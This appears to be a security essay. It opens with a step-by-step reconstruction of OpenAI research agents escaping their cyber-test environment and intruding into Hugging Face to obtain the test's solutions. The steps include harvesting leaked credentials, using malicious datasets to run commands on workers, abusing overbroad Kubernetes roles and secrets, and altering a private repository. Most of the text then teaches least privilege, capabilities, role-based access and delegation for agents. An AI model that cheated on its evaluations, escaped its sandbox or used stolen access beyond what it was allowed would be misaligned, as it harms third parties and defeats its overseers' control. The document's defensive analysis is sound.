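Hugging Face runs a large platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a summary from the company. In it, Hugging Face says the agents inferred that it might host the solutions to their test, and that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat, which OpenAI agrees with. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model trained for persistence, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

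Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (27 July 2026) reconstructs how the agents got in and moved between systems. Their initial access was modest. On 10 July, an agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset, checked that they allowed writing to the platform, and posted them for the other agents. On 11 July, agents uploaded malicious datasets. These caused workers, the programs that process datasets for display, to disclose credentials from their own settings and then to run the agents' commands.

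A worker that processes strangers' files is the part of such a platform that an attacker is most likely to compromise, so it is important to know what else it can reach. These workers ran in a Kubernetes cluster alongside other identities with much wider access. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, a commentary on the timeline, highlights one of these, the service account of a storage driver. A storage driver attaches disks to programs, but this one's role also allowed it to start new programs anywhere in the cluster, including programs with full access to the machine they run on. The agents used that role to become root on one machine and then spread to eleven.

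They could also read the cluster's stored secrets. One secret object in production held 136 keys, so anyone who could read it could use all of them. One key, labelled for automated software builds, let machines join Hugging Face's private network. Another belonged to an internal service connector.

The connector did the most to widen the intrusion. It used one credential across several clusters, which Everywan's company blog describes as separate only in the architecture diagram. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, from noze, reports that a provisioning error had put the connector's account in system:masters, the Kubernetes group whose members skip the authorisation check. The agents used the credential at 22:43 UTC on 11 July.

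| Identity or secret | Access that came with it | What the agents did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset worker | Production credentials in its settings | Read rows from private datasets |
| Storage driver's account | Start programs anywhere in the cluster | Became root on a machine and spread to others |
| One secret object | 136 keys | Took the network key and the connector's credential |
| Service connector | Full administrator rights, shared across clusters | Gained administrator access beyond the first cluster |
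| Private-network key | Enrol machines in the company network | Got past network limits around the source code |
| Source-code credential | Change code and propose changes | Altered a private repository, without a merge or release |

Hugging Face and OpenAI give different accounts of the administrator access. According to trackr.live's reading of Hugging Face's timeline, the agent held full administrator rights on two clusters within one second. OpenAI reports that the agent had administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster, which it used to read an inventory, and separately created a highly privileged program in another. The accounts may differ partly because the companies define administrator access differently, since a program with full access to its host can do much of what an administrator can. In both accounts, the agents went from a single worker to controlling parts of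 several clusters, which OpenAI says took less than 13 hours.

Narrow permissions limited one attack of the same kind on the same kind of worker. An agent running GPT-5.6 took over another worker and obtained the temporary credentials of the machine beneath it. Those credentials let the agent read information about that machine and the program it was running, but Kubernetes refused when the agent tried to list the rest of the cluster and read its secrets. A different agent, with a different account, had already got around these limits.

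Several commentators conclude that ordinary mistakes with credentials caused most of the damage. noze counts three of them, including the connector and the network key, and considers the connector's one bad line of configuration more important than all the newly discovered software flaws in the chain. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise attributes most of what the agents achieved once they could run code to exposed service credentials. This seems right about how far the intrusion spread, though the agents needed software flaws to get out of OpenAI's environment and to make the first worker run their commands.

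Speed made the mistakes more damaging. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, 7,677 of them on 11 July alone. A human intruder could have found the same connector, but perhaps only after weeks of trying other ways in. Hugging Face concludes that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders" (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, 2026). A badly configured account that nobody had noticed for years used to be a fairly small risk, because an attacker also had to notice it.

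### When each company noticed

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week", and the company had cut off the agents' network access by the afternoon of Monday 13 July. By then, the agents had been running commands on Hugging Face's workers for about two days, mostly over a weekend. Several monitoring tools had produced signals during that time, but noze reports that they were not correlated or prioritised highly enough during the attack. An automated system that uses language models to sort alerts eventually connected them. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

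OpenAI had earlier chances. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the company's report as an admission that it missed some signs and failed to act on others. The record runs as follows:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run need not stop.
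- On 5 July, after the package service had failed under the agents' traffic, another alert led responders to an administrator-level compromise. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.
- On 19 July, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended, an alert about unusual identity requests started the investigation that uncovered it.

In early July, the leaders of incident response either did not know about the message board or did not understand what it meant. Each team therefore dealt with a local problem, such as a noisy test or a broken service, while the agents carried what they learned from one run to the next.

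The alert of 19 July concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, in activity that had not contributed to the Hugging Face intrusion. In a familiar pattern, the agents used root access on one machine to obtain full administrator rights over a cluster, which gave them tokens for OpenAI's secrets store, cloud identity service and software build system. Some of the agents had regained access with a signing key left behind from the earlier activity.

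On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, asking whether the breach there had affected its data. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because its own intruder had used them. OpenAI announced its own involvement on 21 July.

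### The damage

OpenAI reported that agents ran code on 41 workers, gained root access on at least one production machine, downloaded four private code repositories, and stole production credentials and limited internal data. Hugging Face confirmed that the agents accessed five datasets containing solutions to ExploitGym and a related test, CyberGym. The agents read the dataset service's internal database but did not write to it, and network records ruled out bulk copying.

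Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models, datasets or hosted applications, and its published software matched the expected versions. The review found no unauthorised changes left in the source code. These findings matter more than the list of stolen files, because the agents had write access to the code and a hidden change there could have reached many of the company's users.

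These findings come from the two companies involved, both of which brought in outside specialists. The companies' accounts agree on most points, which is somewhat reassuring because one was the victim and the other the cause. Raftari still does not claim that his own reconstruction is forensically independent, because participants wrote much of the public record.

Narrower permissions would probably have prevented much of this. If each cluster had had its own limited connector credential, the agents would have had to find a separate way into each one. Storing fewer keys in one object would also have reduced what they gained by reading it. Least privilege could have kept the agents out of the clusters, the private network and the source code, but they might still have obtained some of the private data they wanted, because a dataset worker has to be able to read the data it processes. At least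 one agent retrieved private rows using only a worker's credential.

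## Splitting administrative power into smaller permissions

At Hugging Face, a role meant for attaching disks was enough for the agents to become root. Engineers have been dividing the superuser's power into smaller permissions for decades, but the divisions often fail in this way because someone who holds one seemingly small permission can use it to get the rest.

### Privilege separation: one login through OpenSSH

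OpenSSH is a widely used program for logging in to a server over a network. Its server process used to run as root throughout every connection, because it needed root to check passwords, use the machine's private key and open terminals. A mistake almost anywhere in its code could therefore give a stranger control of the machine, as with Sendmail.

Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, describe how they split this process in two. A small process called the monitor keeps root. A much larger one, the child, handles all the network traffic and has to ask the monitor for anything that requires privilege. Suppose Ana logs in to the firm's server from home:

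1. Her computer connects. The monitor starts a child under an otherwise unused user number and confines it to an empty directory, where it cannot create files.
2. The child agrees encryption keys with Ana's computer. To prove that this is the right server, it needs a signature made with the server's private key. The monitor makes the signature and returns it, but does not release the key.
3. The child receives Ana's username and asks the monitor whether that user may log in.
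4. The child passes on her password. The monitor checks it against the password file, which the child cannot read, and answers yes or no.
5. After a yes, the child packs up the state of the connection, including its encryption keys and any unread data, and exits. The monitor starts a new child, which takes Ana's user number, 104, and unpacks the state. The monitor leaves the unpacking to the new child in case the old one has corrupted the data.
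6. Ana needs a terminal, which only root can create. The monitor opens one and passes it, already open, to the child.

The monitor accepts only the requests that fit the current stage. At the start it accepts two, and the child can make each only once. The child cannot try a password until it has finished the key exchange and submitted a username. If it makes an invalid request, the monitor shuts down and the connection ends. A sandbox outside the program could not apply these rules. It could not detect whether Ana had given the right password, so it would have to allow everything a logged-in user might do.

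About 26,000 lines of code, including outside libraries, took part in serving a login. After the split, 17,589 of them (68%) ran without special privilege. Provos and colleagues estimated from this that two thirds of future programming errors would not let an attacker gain privileges, though they called it a back-of-the-envelope figure, since it assumes that errors are spread evenly through the code. They also examined five known flaws, some of which came to light only after they had written the new version:

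| Location of the flaw | Login needed to exploit it? | Access gained before the split | Access gained after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check on incoming packets | No | Root | An unprivileged process |
| zlib, an outside compression library | No | Root | An unprivileged process |
| Challenge-response login | No | Root | An unprivileged process |
| Channel code | Yes | Root | The attacker's own account |
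| Kerberos ticket handling | Yes | Root | The attacker's own account |

The zlib case is the most persuasive, because no inspection of OpenSSH's own code could have found that flaw. The split changed only about 950 of the 44,000 existing lines, added about 3,000, and made the average login at most seven milliseconds slower. The README file supplied with OpenSSH now describes privilege separation as mandatory.

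The remaining third of the code still runs as root, so a flaw there is as serious as before. In July 2024, the security company Qualys disclosed such a flaw, which could give a remote attacker root access to many Linux machines without a login. An attacker who controls the child can also send the monitor malformed requests, open network connections to other machines that trust this one, or try to exploit the kernel, whose soundness the design depends on.

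### Linux capabilities and "the new root"

Privilege separation reduces the amount of code that runs as root but leaves root's authority undivided. The Linux kernel divides that authority into named pieces called capabilities, which are different from the transferable tickets of the same name described earlier. For example, CAP_SYS_TIME lets a program set the system clock, and CAP_KILL lets it send signals to any other program. An administrator can attach capabilities to a program file, much as Unix programmers used the set-user-ID bit, so that a program for setting the clock starts with only CAP_SYS_TIME instead of all of root's authority.

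Kerrisk (2012), in *CAP_SYS_ADMIN*, counted how often the Linux kernel's source code used each of the 36 capabilities that existed at the time. CAP_SYS_ADMIN accounted for 451 of the 1,167 uses, and CAP_NET_ADMIN, which appeared only in networking code, accounted for another 395. CAP_SYS_ADMIN had more uses than the remaining 34 capabilities combined.

According to Kerrisk, a developer who adds a privileged feature to the kernel has to choose a capability for it with little guidance, and nobody coordinates these choices. The developer knows that system administrators will use the feature, sees a capability with "admin" in its name, and picks it. The figures fit this explanation. Excluding device drivers and code for all but the most common type of processor, CAP_SYS_ADMIN accounted for 16% of capability uses when Linux introduced capabilities and 30% in 2012. With that code included, its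 share rose from 38% to just over 45% by 2019, according to Kerrisk's later comment on the article.

The Linux manual page on man.cx lists mounting file systems among the powers of CAP_SYS_ADMIN, and Ritchie explained in 1977 how a user who could mount a prepared disk could become root. The number of uses alone wouldn't show that the capability is dangerous, since hundreds of uses could all be harmless. Kerrisk considers the game "more or less over" once a program has CAP_SYS_ADMIN, and so calls it the new root.

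Kernel developers have moved some powers out of CAP_SYS_ADMIN. For example, CS50's copy of the Linux manual lists CAP_PERFMON, which they added in Linux 5.8 to cover performance monitoring. Progress is slow partly because older programs still rely on CAP_SYS_ADMIN and would stop working if the kernel no longer accepted it for an operation they use.

Some readers of Kerrisk's article defended the catch-all. One preferred to put new powers into CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which everyone already treats as equivalent to root, because adding a dangerous power to a harmless-looking capability would silently give it to every program that had that capability. Another observed that forty capabilities equivalent to root are no better than one. That is true against attackers, but splitting root's powers can still prevent accidents. A third reader used capabilities to stop a program from overwriting other people's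 files by mistake, even though the program could have switched to the owner's identity and overwritten them deliberately.

### Roles and separation of duty

Role-based access control bases permissions on people's jobs. An administrator gives permissions to a role, such as clerk or auditor, and then assigns people to that role. This is useful because managers know what an accounts clerk's job is, but few could say which kernel operations the clerk needs.

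Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), in *Role-Based Access Controls*, give the example of a bank teller and an accounting supervisor who need to read and write exactly the same files. The teller records deposits and the supervisor makes corrections, so file permissions cannot tell their jobs apart. Their roles therefore consist of transactions, each of which is a program tied to particular data. The system enforces three rules:

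- A person can carry out a transaction only while acting in a role.
- The person must have authorisation for that role.
- The role must have authorisation for that transaction.

Person s can execute transaction t only if AR(s) ∈ RA(s) and t ∈ TA(AR(s)), where AR(s) is the active role of s, RA(s) is the set of roles open to s, and TA(r) is the set of transactions open to role r.

Members of a role cannot pass its permissions on to others. For example, a doctor may prescribe medicine but cannot give that power to a nurse. On Unix, by contrast, the owner of a file decides who else may read it. Ferraiolo and Kuhn consider owner-controlled access inappropriate for many companies and civilian agencies, which own the data their employees handle.

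Roles also save work. If 50 clerks each need the same 20 permissions, granting them individually takes 1,000 entries, while a role takes 20 entries for its permissions and 50 for its members.

Separation of duty means that no one may complete certain sets of transactions alone, such as initiating and authorising a payment. A static rule forbids anyone from holding both the initiator and authoriser roles. This is easy to check but awkward in a small office, where an employee may have to cover for a colleague. A dynamic rule lets someone hold both roles but not authorise a payment they initiated. The system then has to check each user's identity as well as their role, and record who initiated each payment.

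*Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) extends the static rule to permissions. If purchasing manager and accounts manager are mutually exclusive roles, the system can also refuse to give both roles the permission to issue cheques. Otherwise an administrator could undo the separation by adding that permission to the wrong role, even if no user held both roles.

Separation of duty can fail in several other ways. The system compares accounts, not people, so someone with two accounts can perform both duties. Two differently named permissions may allow the same operation. A senior role may inherit the permissions of two junior roles that are supposed to be mutually exclusive, as when a project supervisor inherits from both programmer and tester. Sandhu and colleagues also acknowledge that the model cannot prevent a security officer from configuring roles badly.

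Agents make it easier for one person to have two accounts. If Ana can initiate payments and her agent has its own identity with permission to authorise them, the software treats them as two separate principals and allows the payment. Sandhu and colleagues allowed for users that were "intelligent autonomous agents", but their safeguard was a one-to-one match between accounts and human beings. A firm that uses agents would instead have to record who controls each one, and count the agent and that person as a single party.

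### Mandatory access control

Mandatory access control adds a central policy meant to bind even file owners and root, who can change or ignore ordinary Unix permissions. The best-known example is Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux). *Meeting Critical Security Objectives with Security-Enhanced Linux*, by Loscocco and Smalley, presents it as a way to confine the damage from malicious or flawed programs. SELinux began at the US National Security Agency, where Loscocco worked.

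SELinux puts each running program in a domain and gives each file a type. The policy lists what each domain may do to each type, and the kernel refuses anything not on the list. The policy can also limit people. *Partitioning a Server with NSA SE Linux* explains that each identity has a list of roles it may assume, and each role has a list of domains it may use.

Suppose an attacker takes over the firm's web server and becomes root. The program now has user number 0, so it passes the ordinary check on the password file. The kernel then checks the policy and denies access because no rule lets the web server's domain read that file. The attacker can still do whatever the web server's domain allows, such as reading customers' orders.

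Writing such a policy is laborious because it must include everything each program legitimately does. Fedora Core 2, a version of Linux released in 2004, was the first to support SELinux officially, and its strict policy caused many applications to fail. Within months, Fedora Core 3 replaced it with a policy that confined only critical programs. This was much easier to use, but it left most other programs in a domain with almost no restrictions. On a typical system of this kind, that includes the administrator's root shell, from which one command can switch off enforcement. SELinux therefore restricts root only in programs that the policy confines. The kernel enforces SELinux, so a kernel flaw can also defeat it.

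### How small permissions add up to full control

Suppose Ana's firm has no superuser and has divided its administration among four accounts:

| Account | Direct permissions | Power over other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | Read the invoice mailbox | Start programs that run as the scheduler |
| Scheduler | Start and stop nightly jobs | Edit a script that the role manager runs |
| Role manager | None on business data | Add any account to any role |
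| Ledger account | Read and write the payments ledger | None |

Each account's effective authority can be found from a graph with an arrow from one account to another whenever the first can act with the second's permissions. The invoice agent has an arrow to the scheduler because it can start a program under the scheduler's identity. The scheduler has an arrow to the role manager because whatever it writes into the script runs with the role manager's permissions. The role manager can add itself to any role, so it has arrows to the other three accounts.

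Let P(b) be the direct permissions of account b, and let R(a) be the accounts reachable from a by following arrows, including a itself. The effective authority of a is the union of P(b) over every b in R(a). For the invoice agent, R contains the agent itself, the scheduler (one step away), the role manager (two steps) and the ledger account (three steps). The agent can therefore rewrite the payments ledger, even though its job is to read invoices.

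The scheduler and the role manager can also reach all four accounts, so the firm has replaced its superuser with three accounts that are each equivalent to one. Only the ledger account, which has the most sensitive direct permission, is confined to its own row.

Protecting the script removes the arrow from the scheduler to the role manager. The invoice agent can then only read mail and run nightly jobs, and the scheduler can only run jobs. The role manager can still reach everything, because it can grant itself any permission it lacks. Preventing it from adding itself to roles helps only if it cannot use another account, since it could give the ledger role to that account instead.

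Several Linux capabilities let a program gain further permissions. CAP_SETUID lets it take any user ID, including 0 (root), and CAP_SETFCAP lets it attach any capability to a program file. Permission to start programs is just as powerful when the person starting one can choose the identity it runs under.

Sandhu and colleagues propose making administrative and ordinary roles mutually exclusive, so that security administrators can manage permissions but not use them. They would also restrict each administrator to one part of the organisation, and might let some administrators add members to a role but not remove them. A single chief security officer would still control the administrative roles.

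A computer can trace which accounts can control others almost instantly, even among thousands of accounts, but finding all of those links in the first place is harder. The scheduler has power over the role manager because it can edit a file that the role manager runs. The access list shows the scheduler's permission to edit the file but doesn't show who runs it.

### Whether a right can ever leak

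The calculation also treats the arrows as fixed, but people continually create accounts and folders, and grant and withdraw rights. A firm might want to know whether any sequence of permitted changes could give the invoice agent access to the ledger.

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proved that no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether a user or program could eventually gain a particular right. The paper models a system as an access matrix and a set of commands that change it. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then performs some of six basic operations: enter or delete a right, create or destroy a subject (such as a user or program), and create or destroy an object. For example, a command might let Ana enter "read" for a friend if she owns the file.

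A right leaks if a command adds it to a cell of the access matrix that didn't already contain it. The system is "safe" for that right if no sequence of commands from the starting matrix can make it leak. An owner can always give a right away, so this test is useful only after removing from the matrix the people who are trusted not to do so.

The proof uses Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues showed how to build any of these machines out of permissions:

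1. Each square of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next, which keeps the squares in order.
2. The symbol on a square becomes a right that the subject holds over itself. The machine's current state is another such right, held by the subject at the machine's present position.
3. Each move of the machine becomes a command that deletes the old rights and enters the new ones. If the machine moves past the last square so far, the command creates another subject.

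The right that stands for the final state then appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could always predict leaks could also predict whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible.

This doesn't mean that nobody can prove a particular system safe. It rules out a single method that works for all systems, and restricting the commands can make the question decidable:

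| Restriction | Can an algorithm always decide? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Each command performs one basic operation | Yes, but probably slowly for large cases |
| No command creates subjects or objects | Yes, but probably very slowly |
| No command deletes or destroys anything | No |
| As above, and each command checks at most one right | Yes |
| Take-grant rules | Yes, in time proportional to the system's size |

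The two rows about systems without deletion come from *Decidability*, a set of university lecture slides from 2014. Harrison and colleagues proved the results in the rows above them, and considered the one-operation case too limited to be useful. Even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two operations.

The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* dates the take-grant model to the same year. In this model, one account can take another's rights or grant its own, along arrows much like those in the example above. *Access Control Systems* notes that the model gains its speed by giving up many of the policies that the general model can express.

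Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in the 1976 paper. One was in the proof about commands with a single operation, which wrongly assumed that deletions never matter. They corrected the proof, and the main result stands. They also doubted that the original definition of a leak was the intended one, because it counts a right that someone deletes and then restores. The question remains undecidable if a leak instead means that a right appears where it was absent at the start.

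Firms benefit from keeping the rules for changing permissions simple. A firm can check current permissions under any rules, but predicting future ones is much easier if agents cannot create accounts or grant rights.

### Containers, service accounts and roles for agents

A firm can split an agent much as OpenSSH is split. The model runs in a process that has no credentials, and a small separate program holds them and performs only permitted requests. OpenSSH's programmers had an easier task, though, because every login goes through the same stages and they could write down the permitted requests once.

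Containers often confine the part that runs the agent's commands. A container gives a group of programs its own view of the file system and network, and can withhold most capabilities from them, but it normally shares the host machine's kernel, so a kernel flaw may let the agent escape. CAP_SYS_ADMIN or access to the service that starts other containers may also let it escape. A coding agent may need access to that service to test its work, but if it can ask the service for a container with full access to the host, its own container hardly limits it.

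Giving each agent its own service account means administrators must maintain many small sets of permissions. Roles reduced the number of entries for the 50 clerks because they all did the same job. The firm's 200 agents each need a different 5 of its 1,000 resources. At one permission per resource, direct grants take 1,000 entries, and giving each agent a separate role adds 200 more to record membership.

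The firm could instead group the agents into ten roles of 20, which would be much easier to review. But each role would have to cover 100 resources, so every agent would have access to 20 times as many resources as it needs. If each agent still has a 0.1% daily chance of going wrong, independently of the others, the expected exposure would rise from 1 resource a day to about 20.

Sandhu and colleagues wrote in 1996 that large systems could have hundreds or thousands of roles, and called managing them "a formidable task". At half an hour per role, reviewing 2,000 roles would take 1,000 hours, or about half a year of one person's working time. A firm that skips these reviews will accumulate the same unused permissions as before, split across smaller roles.

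Ferraiolo and Kuhn expected a role's transactions to change slowly while people joined and left. But the same agent often stays in place for months while its work changes with every request.

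## Delegating authority to agents and sub-agents

Roles and service accounts fix a program's permissions before it receives any requests. A program that works for many people needs a different part of its authority for each request, and may have to pass some of that authority on to other programs. If it uses the wrong part, it becomes a confused deputy, like the backup program and the old Unix mail command.

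### The compiler and the billing file

The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy (1988), who tells a "nearly true story" from the late 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, in a system directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded statistics about which language features people used in a file in SYSX, so Tymshare gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory. The compiler could also write debugging output to a file that the user named.

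Tymshare's billing records were also in SYSX. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write in SYSX, found the licence and allowed the request. The compiler then overwrote the billing records, which were lost.

Hardy considers several fixes. The compiler could refuse any output file in SYSX, but some users had legitimate access to that directory. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to change the compiler whenever Tymshare added another. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the compiler received its licence, which gave it authority over SYSX no matter who was running it. In Hardy's words, the compiler then ran with "authority stemming from two sources", its user and its licence,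 and it had no way to specify which one to use.

Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its own authority and its user's. This would have protected the billing file, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. When Hardy last wrote down the rule for opening a file, it contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

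### The agent as a deputy

An agent that reads strangers' messages while holding its user's access is in the same position as the compiler. Suppose the invoice agent at Ana's firm works with Ana's login, and a malicious invoice tells it to forward her correspondence:

| | Tymshare's compiler | Invoice agent with Ana's login |
|---|---|---|
| Authority held for every request | Write to any file in SYSX | Everything Ana can do |
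| Who chose the target | The user | The sender of the invoice |
| Target | The billing file | An outside email address |
| What the system checked | Whether the compiler could write there | Whether Ana could send mail |

In both cases the check succeeds because it concerns the deputy's authority, and the person who chose the target had none.

The agent is harder to fix than the compiler. The compiler had separate code for statistics and debugging output, so a programmer could mark each piece with the authority it should use. A language model handles Ana's requests and a stranger's invoice with the same code, so it would be unwise to rely on it to choose the right authority each time.

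### A reference that carries its own permission

Hardy's solution was capabilities, the tickets described earlier (not the Linux kind), each of which names a resource and permits its use. The idea dates from the 1960s, when designers of time-sharing computers proposed giving each computation a list of capabilities. Each capability pointed to one object and specified whether the computation could read, write or execute it.

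In a capability system, Tymshare would have given the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and each user would have supplied another for the debugging output. The user in the story could not have supplied one for the billing file because he didn't have one, and knowing the file's name would not have given him access.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term "ambient authority" for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. Unix file permissions are an example. When a program tries to open a file by name, the kernel checks the program's user ID, and the program does not specify which authority it means to use. The paper compares this to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens by magic if it considers the visitor worthy.

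A firm could apply the same idea to an agent. If Ana asks for a list of unpaid invoices, the runtime could give the agent one reference for reading this week's invoices and another for replying to Ana. The agent couldn't forward anything to an email address in a stranger's invoice, because it has no reference that permits sending mail there and the invoice can't supply one.

This helps less when the agent legitimately needs a dangerous reference. If Ana also asks it to answer suppliers, it must be able to send mail outside the firm, and an injected instruction may cause it to send the wrong thing. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that capabilities make it possible to avoid confusion but don't guarantee it. A program also has to keep track of the purpose of each capability it holds, which a language model may fail to do.

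### Revocation and confinement

Critics of capabilities have long objected that nobody can revoke one, since only its holder can delete it. They also object that a holder can pass a capability on to anyone, so nobody can confine it to a particular group of programs.

Miller and colleagues answer the first objection with a method from 1974 that uses two small programs. Suppose Ana wants to lend the invoice agent access to a folder. She gives the agent a capability for a forwarder, which passes requests on to the folder, rather than a capability for the folder itself. She keeps a capability for a switch that turns the forwarder off. When she turns it off, the agent still has its capability but can no longer use it to reach the folder. The same is true for every sub-agent that received a copy from the agent.

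The objection about confinement comes largely from an argument made in 1984. A program with low security clearance stores its capability for writing to a public area in that area. A program with high clearance can then read the capability and use it to copy secrets there. Miller and colleagues reply that this works only if programs can send capabilities wherever they can send data. In most capability systems, the kernel keeps capabilities separate from data, and a program can pass a capability only to another program for which it already holds one. If no path of capabilities connects a group of programs to the rest of the system, nothing the group holds can get out.

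Miller and Shapiro explain that earlier researchers thought they had proved both objections because they considered only the graph of who holds which permissions. The proofs left out programs like the forwarder, whose behaviour controls access.

But Miller and colleagues concede that both objections are correct if capabilities work like keys that anyone can copy. This matters a lot for agents because most web credentials are strings of characters. An agent that can see one can paste it into an email or a message board, as the OpenAI agents did with the users' credentials they found on Hugging Face. This is another reason to keep credentials where the model cannot see them.

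### Narrowing a token with macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token, called a macaroon, that can be copied like any string but also restricted before it is passed on. Its holder can make a narrower macaroon from it without contacting the service that issued it, and nobody can turn the narrower one back into the original.

The construction uses HMAC, a standard function that takes a key and a message and produces a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but working backwards from the code to the key is infeasible. The service starts with a secret key K and a public identifier, id. Each restriction, called a caveat, then adds one link to a chain:

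s₀ = HMAC(K, id)

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the text of the i-th caveat. Each code is the key for the next one. The token contains the identifier, all the caveats in plain text, and only the last code.

Suppose the firm's file service issues the main agent a token for all files. The main agent asks one sub-agent to check the invoices, and that sub-agent asks a second to add up the totals before the office closes:

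| Holder | Caveats in the token | Code in the token | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | None | s₀ = HMAC(K, id) | Any operation on all files |
| First sub-agent | folder = invoices; operation = read | s₂, computed from s₀ in two steps | Reading the invoices folder |
| Second sub-agent | The same two, and time < 17:00 | s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "time < 17:00") | Reading the invoices folder until 17:00 |

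The main agent computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "folder = invoices") and then s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "operation = read"). It gives the first sub-agent s₂ but not s₀ or s₁.

At 16:30 the second sub-agent asks to read an invoice and presents its token. The file service looks up K, recomputes the chain from the plain text and confirms that it ends in s₃. It then checks each caveat against the request. The folder, operation and time all fit, so it allows the request, though it would refuse the same request at 17:05.

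The second sub-agent cannot remove the time limit, because a token with only the first two caveats has to end in s₂, which the sub-agent never received and cannot work out from s₃. If it changes 17:00 to 23:00, the code the service recomputes no longer matches. It can add a new caveat, "time < 23:00", but the earlier limit still applies because the service requires every caveat to hold.

However, the first sub-agent's token has no time limit. If the main agent wanted all the work to stop at 17:00, it should have added that caveat itself. The first sub-agent could also have passed on its own token unchanged. Macaroons guarantee that authority never grows as agents pass it on, but each holder decides how much to remove.

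A caveat can also require fresh proof from another service, such as confirmation that nobody has cancelled the token or that an abuse-detection service has approved the request. Birgisson and colleagues consider these third-party caveats their main innovation. They acknowledge that only the target service can verify a macaroon, which is a clear disadvantage compared with public-key certificates. Giving K to a second service would let it issue tokens of its own. They outline a public-key version that avoids this problem.

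Agents now mostly rely on the OAuth standard. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for an agent identity protocol, points out that only the authorisation server can narrow an OAuth token. To give a sub-agent less access, an agent has to exchange its token at the server for a narrower one at every hand-off.

*CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) compares this exchange with a system built on macaroons. With macaroons, delegation operations were 30 times faster, delegation added half as much delay, and the system used as little as a third of the bandwidth. The system's designers made these measurements themselves. Services in CAPMAS still check macaroons with the central identity provider when an agent uses them, so an outage there would stop the agents' work under either arrangement.

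### Borrowed identity and the audit trail

Narrowing a token limits what a sub-agent can do but may leave no record of which sub-agent did it. Suppose someone at Ana's firm finds that an agent opened the salary file at 16:12, and nobody remembers asking for it. What the log shows depends on the credential the agent used:

| Credential | Log entry |
|---|---|
| Ana's own token | Ana read the salary file |
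| The agent's own credential | Agent 12 read the salary file |
| A delegation record | Agent 12 read the salary file, for agent 7, for Ana |

When the agents use Ana's token, they impersonate her and have all her access. Veski and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a project lead's salary. If the database agent mistakenly issues a command to delete the project, the database allows it because the user has permission to delete the project.

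If each agent has only its own credential, the firm can identify agent 12 and revoke its access without affecting the others. But the log doesn't show who asked for the file. As with the office's shared agent, a colleague who lacks permission to open the file can ask agent 12 to open it, and the agent will use its own permission to do so, as the compiler used its licence.

A delegation record solves both problems if the system also uses it to decide access. Veski and colleagues argue that every agent should have a fixed identity, and that a request should use only the permissions that every member of the delegation chain has. Suppose Ana can read and write the ledger, agent 7 can read the ledger and send mail, and agent 12 can read the ledger and the salary file. When agent 12 works for agent 7 on Ana's behalf, it can only read the ledger.

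An ordinary macaroon doesn't provide this record, because it lists the restrictions without showing who added them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore keeps the whole chain alongside the final permissions, so that a rule can depend on who delegated to whom. In *AgentCap* (2026), each agent signs what it passes on. To check a token, the system works back from the last agent to the original grant. At each step it verifies the signature, confirms that the permissions did not grow and checks that the step hasn't been revoked, so revoking agent 7's delegation would also stop agent 12. AgentCap's rules also specify which types of agent can delegate to which others, and how long the chain can become.

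Sources disagree somewhat about whether OAuth already keeps such a record. According to *AIP*, exchanging a token produces a new one with no trace of the original chain. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) points out that the token exchange standard has a field for the acting party, and that these fields can be nested to record the whole chain. *AIP*'s criticism therefore seems fair only for systems that leave the field out.

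Investigators would want to know about the stranger whose email misled agent 12, but even a complete chain omits that person because it lists only those who passed on authority.

### The Bounded Agents theorem

Muruaga, an independent researcher, has tried to state precisely what narrowing guarantees. In his model, a gateway outside the agents holds the permissions, narrows them at every hand-off and checks every action. A scope S = (R, A, D, X) consists of the permitted resources R, the permitted types of action A, the permitted classes of data D and a set X of pairs of action types that must not occur together. When one principal delegates to another, the gateway combines the first one's scope with the scope of the second one's role:

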